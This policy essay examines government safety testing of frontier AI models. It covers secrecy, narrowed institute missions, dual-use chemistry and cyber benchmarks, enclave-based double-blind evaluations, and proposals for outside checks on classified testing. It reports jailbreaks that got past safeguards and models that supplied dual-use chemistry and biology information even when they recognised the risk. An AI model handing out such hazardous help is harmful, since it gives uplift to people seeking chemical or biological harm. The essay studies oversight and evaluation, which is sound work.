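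Suppose a company knows of ten ways past its safeguards, and only one is serious. If the testers can only advise, the company gains by disclosing all ten, because the testers may help fix them. If disclosing any of the ten could cost the company weeks of sales, and it doesn't know which ones would, it has a reason to disclose none. Clear public criteria would make it safe to disclose the nine minor ones, but the company would still be tempted to hide the serious one, which the testers most need to know about.

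The predicted drop in cooperation has not happened so far. Anthropic offered the government more access after the suspension, and OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process, so fear may explain some of this cooperation. A developer can also submit a model on time without disclosing its most serious flaw.

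OpenAI quickly repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent with no threat of a ban, so supporters of stronger powers go too far when they say that findings without consequences protect nobody. But that repair was easy, and persuasion is less likely to work when the remedy is to withdraw a new product, as officials discovered during hours of talks with Anthropic. If Fable 5 was dangerous, only compulsion could have stopped its use that day, but if it wasn't, the government deprived customers around the world of a useful product for more than two weeks.

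Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, so its objection to the June order was about how officials used their power. Outside researchers also limit what a developer can gain by staying silent. Amazon, which sells access to Claude and also makes competing models, found the technique that led to the suspension despite Anthropic's own pre-launch testing.

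## The harms and the testers that government testing leaves out

The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 all arose from security fears, mainly about hacking. Government testers pay much less attention to harms that need no attacker, such as a chatbot giving poorer people worse advice or revealing someone's private details. Britain originally planned to test for these harms too, and civil rights groups joined the US institute's research consortium, but in 2025 both governments narrowed their institutes' missions. Some critics think treating AI as a security problem leaves out other harms and the people who study them.

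### The changes of mission in 2025

In November 2023 British officials wanted their new institute to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a government policy paper from the same month, made societal impacts one of four priorities for testing. Those impacts included privacy harms, manipulation, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy.

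The institute did at least some of this work. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported a test in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. Staff invented teenagers with different interests and personalities, and checked whether the advice changed with their sex or their parents' jobs. The test required no secret knowledge or unprotected model. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

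In February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would gain a criminal misuse team to study crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The announcement mentions neither privacy nor manipulation, so it is unclear whether the institute would cover those harms.

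Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" and told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Those claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper or the careers test. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped.

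In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained the change by saying that the institute's staff are scientists and not politicians, so they don't decide what counts as bias or discrimination. It is reasonable not to want officials to define fairness, and the careers test didn't require them to. It measured how the advice varied with the parents' jobs, and readers could judge the result for themselves.

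In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce bias. This work may well be useful, but it doesn't replace tests of frontier models. Kyle still addressed loss of control, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

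The American change affected the institute's stated purpose more than its tests. Its two full reports from 2024 covered subjects such as biology, hacking and software development, so it had no published bias test to drop. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the renamed centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also check foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulations had been used "under the guise of national security".

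Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the new centre as continuing the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The work on biology and hacking continued, so MacKenzie's reading fits the tests better, but the stated purpose fits Carvao's because the new list of tasks includes promoting American industry and not protecting the public from discrimination or invasions of privacy.

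CAISI did test DeepSeek's models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party narratives three months after the change, so a security mandate can cover biased output when officials want it to.

| Harm | Government testing now | Other testing |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CAISI and UK AISI for biology and chemistry; the NNSA for nuclear risks, though it is unclear whether it still tests Claude | Developers, specialist firms and some outside researchers |
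| Cyberattack | CAISI, UK AISI, and the NSA under the June 2026 order | Developers, security firms and academics |
| Loss of control | UK AISI; CAISI's 2025 mission does not mention it | Developers and independent evaluators such as METR |
| Discrimination | Not a focus of either institute | Mostly outside researchers, on released models |
| Privacy | Not in CAISI's 2025 mission or UK AISI's 2025 announcement | Mostly outside researchers, on released models |
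| Consumer harm | UK AISI for fraud and some other crimes | No standard test for AI agents |

The last row matters more as companies sell agents that act for their customers. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier tests would check only whether it booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake it made in the process.

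### What became of the US consortium

Civil society's main formal route into the US institute was a consortium that NIST set up alongside it. NIST's original call for members was open to all organisations interested in AI safety that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, and the consortium launched with about 200 members. The member list (NIST, 2024) includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS and the Center for Democracy and Technology. It also includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, several banks and defence contractors such as Northrop Grumman.

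Membership in the consortium didn't necessarily let these groups test anything. NIST described it as a place for dialogue and shared research projects, which doesn't promise access to developers' unreleased models. In September 2024, academics and civil society leaders met the institute's staff to discuss its priorities. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), they wanted a clearer mission and a scope that covered "a spectrum of risks and harms".

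It is hard to tell whether the consortium gave them any influence. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

NIST then changed the terms of membership twice. In March 2025 it removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, according to a WIRED story that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. In the new agreement, NIST asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on tracking where digital content comes from and on labelling synthetic content.

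The group had grown to more than 280 organisations by May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. It would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote American AI. Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment. One of the consortium's six task groups has "Bias Effects" in its name, but it works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and resistance to attack. It aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Some of that work could also protect consumers, but it is very different from testing whether a model treats loan applicants fairly.

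The amendment also limits what members can say. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, members may describe the consortium in public only with a set three-sentence statement. NIST says it will "take appropriate action" against anyone who goes further. Members must also send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance before publishing them. That rule presumably covers only articles about the consortium, since NIST could hardly review everything its members write. A fair housing group could join and still criticise AI companies, but it couldn't tell the public that the consortium was ignoring discrimination.

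NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests they had slowed or stopped. It is unclear how many of the original civil society groups signed the amendment.

### Scale AI and DualChem

Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses, was on the same 2024 member list as the civil rights groups. In February 2025 it announced its own research agreement with the institute. It published the first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

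DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Specialists selected them, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Older chemistry benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests, but DualChem contains realistic questions whose answers could help someone develop either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

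Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally right about 50% of the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't find this.

This finding is useful evidence about safeguards, and Scale could publish it without revealing a recipe. It is weaker evidence about uplift, which Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team also wanted to study. A model can give a correct answer that a novice would have found online anyway, so measuring uplift requires novices. Scale did this in a separate biology study that compared people using language models with people using only the internet. The people with models did better on nearly all tasks, and almost 90% reported no meaningful difficulty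 getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The study took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't show that the participants could have done the work in a laboratory.

Both projects show that a private company can run fairly hazardous tests and keep the questions confidential. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build more benchmarks "across any domains that they care about". CAISI could presumably have asked for one on discrimination in hiring or lending. The choice of chemistry reflects what the government wanted to test rather than a lack of suitable methods.

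Scale's involvement doesn't make up for civil society groups losing their role. A testing firm can check whether an answer about synthesis is correct, but it has less reason than a fair housing group to ask who is harmed when a landlord uses the same model to screen tenants. It also hopes for more government work, so it has a reason to keep to the subjects officials choose.

### The exclusion argument

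Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks the administration is using national security to justify discretion and secrecy. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, he said that this overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions "in the public eye".

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, told the Associated Press that it is unclear what role government testing is supposed to play if the government also encourages developers to do their own testing or hire outside evaluators.

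The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, criticised the emphasis on weapons before the 2025 changes. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, argued that a focus on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of AI already used in military surveillance and targeting. They were especially concerned about personal data in commercial models. Neither AI Now nor Signal was on the consortium's first member list.

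None of these critics makes the whole case for exclusion, but their complaints suggest an argument that goes like this:

1. Hazardous tests need secrecy.
2. Secrecy requires testers with security clearances.
3. Clearances favour people with security expertise.
4. Those people concentrate on security harms, which crowd out the others.
5. Because the testing is secret, nobody outside can check the findings.

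Hazardous tests don't always need secrecy. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a cyber benchmark built with researchers from the company depthfirst, has 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities, each with three requests: analyse the flaw, prove that it exists, and write an exploit. It scored how much each answer reduced an attacker's remaining work, and found that models didn't distinguish well between low-risk and high-risk requests. *SciHazard* (2026) lists five earlier benchmarks on hazardous science, mostly in chemistry, biology and similar fields, and adds questions across 12 disciplines.

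But secrecy may matter more as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide new information about frontier models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. The answers to those difficult tasks would probably also do the most harm if they spread.

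The argument is weakest where it links secrecy to clearances. The NNSA's nuclear tests and the NSA's benchmark require a clearance because both use classified information. But in its 2025 statement, the Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of leading "unclassified evaluations". Scale kept its unclassified questions private, and UK AISI has done the same with some of its hacking challenges. The British claim in 2023 that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" was therefore too broad.

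An institute can employ experts on social harms as well as security. In 2024 the British institute had a team on societal impacts, under the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, alongside its work on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. A clearance system does favour people who already work in security, and a lawyer who studies housing discrimination would struggle to show a need to know how officials test for nerve agents. But work on societal impacts, such as comparing careers advice for teenagers, did not require a clearance.

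Both institutes have shifted their attention from discrimination to security harms, and clearances don't explain the shift. In Britain, a minister announced it as policy. CAISI's small budget might explain some of the shift in the United States, but money is a weaker explanation for UK AISI, which is much better funded and still dropped its focus on bias.

Outsiders can check the findings of some tests more fully than others. They can't check the NNSA's conclusions about Claude at all, and they have little to check in the United States now that CAISI's reports have halted. But they can repeat UK AISI's careers test on any chatbot they can use, and METR will be able to read the transcripts of the institute's July incident.

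The argument therefore does not explain why the institutes neglect other harms. Toh's version is easier to defend because it depends on how politicians describe the problem, not on clearances. If officials treat every decision about a model as a security matter, they can leave out consumer harm without having to explain why, even though tests for it are safe to run.

### Whether outside research can fill the gap

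The usual reply to the critics is that people outside government can test for most of these harms themselves. In an afternoon, a researcher with an ordinary account could ask the model in the careers test for ten recommendations for each family. The model would typically recommend becoming a diplomat about nine times for the affluent family and about once for the other.

The reply works less well for harms that appear only when other organisations use a model. A bank might combine it with its own instructions and customer records to decide who gets a loan, and a researcher with an ordinary account can't see either. The 2023 British plan proposed testing for societal harms partly after release, with usage data and incident reports. Developers and their customers hold most of that information. To test an agent that books flights, a researcher would also need a record of every step it takes.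 A government institute could request such records from developers under its agreements, as UK AISI already does for internal details of safeguards.

Defenders of government testing also argue that it doesn't prohibit outside research. That is largely true except for nuclear weapons, although researchers who study weapons risks face some legal danger. In 2026 outsiders published *CyberDualEval* and *SciHazard*, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5. But Amazon is a poor example of an outsider, because it sells access to Claude and its chief executive could call the Treasury Secretary.

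Developers restrict outside research more than governments do. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy forbids users from bypassing a model's guardrails to obtain harmful output without the company's authorisation. OpenAI's terms also forbid users from bypassing its safety measures. These rules make sense against criminals, but they also apply to academics studying how easily safeguards fail, and they let the company decide who may do this research.

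OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI when the institute tested its safeguards in 2025. An academic with the same skills but no agreement with OpenAI would probably have had to stop early or keep opening new accounts.

Even researchers with permission depend on the developer's goodwill, since a company can limit their access or stop working with them, as the Associated Press noted in November 2026.

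So the second reply is very weak for tests of safeguards on closed models, where outsiders need the company's consent for work that might embarrass it. It is much stronger for open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own computers without permission. It is also fairly strong for discrimination and many privacy harms in released chatbots, because a tester can often ask ordinary questions without having to get past any safeguards. But outsiders can usually run those tests only after the public has started using the model, while UK AISI can run its own before release and has decided not to focus on bias.

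## Proposals for outside checks on secret testing

Many critics of secret testing accept that parts of it must stay secret, and several have proposed ways for someone other than the testing agency to check the work. Three proposals would give more people access to classified findings: assessment by federally funded research centres, classified reports to Congress, and security clearances for independent experts. The others would set up checks on what developers do, or make it easier for outsiders to run tests that don't require government secrets.

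| Proposal | What it protects | Who could check | Main cost | Access to classified findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | Questions, model and results | Contractors who work for the government | Extra time before officials designate a model | Yes |
| Double-blind tests | Questions and model | An outside evaluator, if the developer agrees | Legal agreements and code review | Not on an ordinary commercial cloud |
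| Layered disclosure | Questions and detailed results | Legislators, and the public in part | A security review of every report | Legislators only |
| Cleared independent experts | Nothing new, since more people see the secrets | Experts whom the government accepts | Months of background checks | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators and private audits | Company secrets | Evaluators working with the developer | Fees and staff time | No |

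### Research centres as assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the tests behind the classified cyber benchmark. Outside organisations such as universities run these centres under long government contracts. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) counts 41 of them, including Los Alamos. Many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to the centres, so they can compete for specialists more easily than agencies can. They can also see government and company secrets that an ordinary contractor can't.

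The federation names four centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity as candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Developers would not pay the centres, and the centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so a centre would have no stake in whether officials designate a particular company's model. The federation compares its plan to FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use, in which an assessor examines the product and officials decide. In FedRAMP, however, the cloud company usually hires and pays the assessor.

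The centres depend on the government instead. Federal rules require them to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, but also to disclose their activities fully to their sponsor. Gallo notes that the main sponsor of a Defense Department centre must approve all work before it goes on contract. The NSA sponsors one of the four candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. If the department chose that centre, the centre would be assessing a benchmark whose threshold is set by the head of the NSA, which funds it.

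A centre such as Lincoln Laboratory is probably independent enough to catch technical mistakes. Its engineers have little reason to hide a setup error or a computing limit that makes a model look weaker than it is, and contracts of up to five years give the centres some security. But a centre couldn't be relied on to find out whether the NSA Director designated a model for a bad reason, because the department could decline to commission that work. The plan would therefore do more to catch errors than to address the Director's double role as standard-setter and judge. Sending the centre's findings to a congressional committee as well would help, and would take very little extra work.

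A different sponsor would help too. The Energy Department sponsors 16 centres and NIST sponsors one. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a new centre under the Commerce Department, whose work would include evaluating models. But before an agency creates a centre, it must show that no existing organisation can do the work. Every sponsor also answers to the same president.

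The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and staff. The delay could matter more than the expense. The hypothetical model Heron solved 64 benchmark tasks against a threshold of 60. If an assessor had needed ten days to check that result, the government would have had 20 days with Heron instead of 30, unless the company postponed its release to trusted partners. Officials could avoid most of the delay by having a centre check the benchmark once, and again whenever they changed it. This would catch badly designed tasks but miss mistakes in a particular run.

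The other half of the plan, publishing criteria for trusted partners, is much easier. NIST would publish them after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA, and would base them on what a partner does. The criteria might require a partner to run a water, power or payment system and be able to keep the model secure. Publishing them would not reveal any test questions or results, and a rural utility that officials turned down could see which condition it had failed to meet.

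### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Technical methods could let an outsider test a model without receiving a copy of it or showing the developer the questions. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with data its owners won't share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for keeping models or questions confidential. The announcement contains no results, so the evidence that these methods work comes from OpenMined's projects with other partners, which used the same software, PySyft.

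In the classic example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a simple program, check that it is running on a sealed computer, and each send it their balance. The program outputs which of them is richer and deletes everything else.

In an AI test, the sealed computer is a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which the company that owns the data centre can't read. The chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that works roughly like this:

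1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test. The developer can supply a fake model so that the evaluator can write code that will work with the real one.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
3. Both sides ask for the signed fingerprint and check that it matches the software they expect.
4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, each with the code it needs. Either side can black out secret parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
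5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing and approving the test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including only 71 seconds of computing time.

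The first tests with real secrets came in 2026, on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The questions covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff mark them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with private questions about content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

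The pilot shows that two organisations can do this with a real commercial model, but not that the evaluator can stop trusting the developer. Google couldn't remove all of its proprietary code in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody had inspected or checked against the approved list. Google's services also signed and verified the report that the enclave was running the right software. In theory, a cloud company would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to break an enclave's protection. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer AVERI was hiding its questions from. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, but a sceptical evaluator would want a different cloud company next time.

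The pilot also used a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. An enclave slows the computing by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is the human work of agreeing contracts and reviewing code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) found that earlier outside studies typically needed long legal agreements, a secure building or limits on what researchers could ask. An enclave can replace the secure building, but legal agreements are still needed.

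*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) singles out cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies as the uses where the protection matters most. Even with encryption, classified questions would still have to stay on an approved system, and someone with a clearance would still have to mark the answers. The NNSA could perhaps use an enclave to test an unreleased Claude model without being able to copy it, but the public would learn no more about the results than it does now.

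The method could be more useful for private but unclassified tests, such as Scale AI's chemistry questions. An independent laboratory could test a closed model without giving the developer its answer key, so they would have less need for a government intermediary. The developer would still have to agree. And because the laboratory can't see the model, it would need some other proof that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

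### One result in three versions

Under layered disclosure, officials describe the same test at three levels of detail: a public summary, a fuller version for legislators, and a classified annex. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August asked for an answer partly in this form.

Suppose Heron is released on 24 March 2027, after the maker of the water-treatment controller has repaired the flaw that allowed Heron to take it over. The three versions could read as follows.

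| Version | What it would say about Heron |
|---|---|
| Public summary | Officials tested Heron in January. The NSA Director designated it a covered frontier model because it could attack some industrial equipment without human help. The company strengthened its safeguards, and a manufacturer repaired its product before the release. |
| Version for legislators | Heron passed the threshold by less than the test's likely margin of error, and officials didn't repeat the test. They asked the company to delay the release by two weeks, and it refused. The trusted partners were a bank, a water utility and a maker of industrial controllers. |
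| Classified annex | Heron solved 64 tasks against a threshold of 60. The annex lists the tasks, names the controller, explains the attack and includes the full transcripts. |

The legislators' version would be the most useful for oversight. It shows that the designation was a close call and that the company turned down a request, neither of which would help an attacker. Members of Congress don't need a clearance to read classified material, but their staff do, so an unclassified middle version would let many more people work on it.

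Some critics of the current secrecy want something similar. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a Homeland Security News Wire article from the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that officials should hide details an attacker could use. But it argues that nothing justifies hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking benchmark classified and adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether officials will review their model. Export rules for computer chips already use similar public measures. A screen based on computing power would be easy to apply, but it could miss a small model that was unusually good at hacking.

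Congress could also make disclosure mandatory. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill described in the same article, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. Another bill, S. 2938, would create a testing programme at the Energy Department to give Congress data for its oversight of AI, according to Congress Docket. The programme would include "classified, independent third-party assessments and blind model evaluations" where feasible, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki.

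Companies can currently learn more about the rules than legislators can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the review framework, The Next Web reported, while the senators were still asking how officials would classify models.

The main weakness of layered disclosure is that the tested agency's own government writes all three versions. Officials could leave an embarrassing failure out of the public summary, and the few legislators who read about it in the annex could not lawfully reveal it. An auditor with access to all three, such as the Government Accountability Office, could confirm that the summary was fair without revealing the secrets. Each report would also need a security review, which might take days or weeks, but this is a small drawback if the alternative is publishing nothing.

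### Clearances for independent experts

The US government has given independent experts access to nuclear weapons and intelligence secrets before. The results were useful, but the experts were easy to sideline.

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly university professors, who have studied classified problems for the government since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed research on how plutonium ages inside nuclear weapons and concluded that it should last at least 100 years in most types of weapon. The NNSA released an unclassified summary. Congress and the public could then question the need for a large new factory to make replacement plutonium parts, without learning how the weapons worked.

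But JASON depends on the agencies it advises. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped sponsoring the group in 2002 after JASON refused to accept members DARPA had chosen. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its main contract with the group. Other government offices took over as sponsors both times, but an adviser that has to find a new sponsor after a disagreement has a reason to be careful about what it says.

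The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a stronger legal position, because Congress created it by statute. Its five members can see classified information about counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014 the board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of members also concluded that the programme had no sound legal basis.

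The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the NSA's bulk collection of phone records only after Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. The board had no members for several years while the NSA was collecting the records. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left one member, too few for the board to work normally.

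A similar panel for AI could include a biologist, a security researcher and a civil rights lawyer. It would read the classified annexes and publish its own opinion. Officials could remove secrets from the opinion but not criticism. The lawyer could ask what evidence officials used to restrict a model and whether they treated companies alike, which would partly answer critics who say that secret testing excludes people like her.

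Judging by JASON and the privacy board, the panel would need money that the tested agencies can't withdraw and members whom the president can't easily dismiss. Congress could provide the money. Protecting the members is harder, because courts have recently given presidents more freedom to remove officials. Clearances would take months, and cleared experts must let the government review anything they write on the subject, often for life, which some academics would refuse to do. The panel should be small, because each additional person with access slightly increases the risk of a leak.

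### Private evaluators and auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month they signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Both commitments are voluntary. Illinois will require audits by law, but only from 2028, and developers will probably release several more generations of models before then.

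Outside evaluators can check how a developer carried out its own assessment or test the model again by independent methods (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Checking the developer's assessment is cheaper, but it can miss a danger that the developer never tested for. Testing the model again recreates the hazard of the original tests, although an evaluator who works on the developer's premises doesn't need to take away a copy of the model.

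An embedded evaluator could check things that CAISI and UK AISI can't easily see, such as whether a developer gave government testers its newest model and whether it told them about its most serious known jailbreak. The evaluator could also see what the company changed after a warning, instead of relying on a blog post about it.

This depends on how much freedom the evaluator has. NPR reported that external evaluators face a power imbalance and potential conflicts of interest, with no uniform rules to protect them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the new access gives useful results. Even evaluators with that freedom may not learn enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the specific settings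 of the test. A developer should therefore let evaluators choose their own tests and publish what they find, after a short check for hazardous details.

None of these private routes gives access to classified findings. An evaluator inside Anthropic could see only the summaries of Claude's nuclear tests that the NNSA gives the company. Illinois can make a company open its files to an auditor, but no state can grant the auditor a federal clearance. If a developer's staff with clearances receive a classified result from the NSA, an embedded evaluator could read it only with a clearance and a need to know. The evaluator could still report that the company went ahead with a release despite the government's objection, as long as the objection itself wasn't classified.
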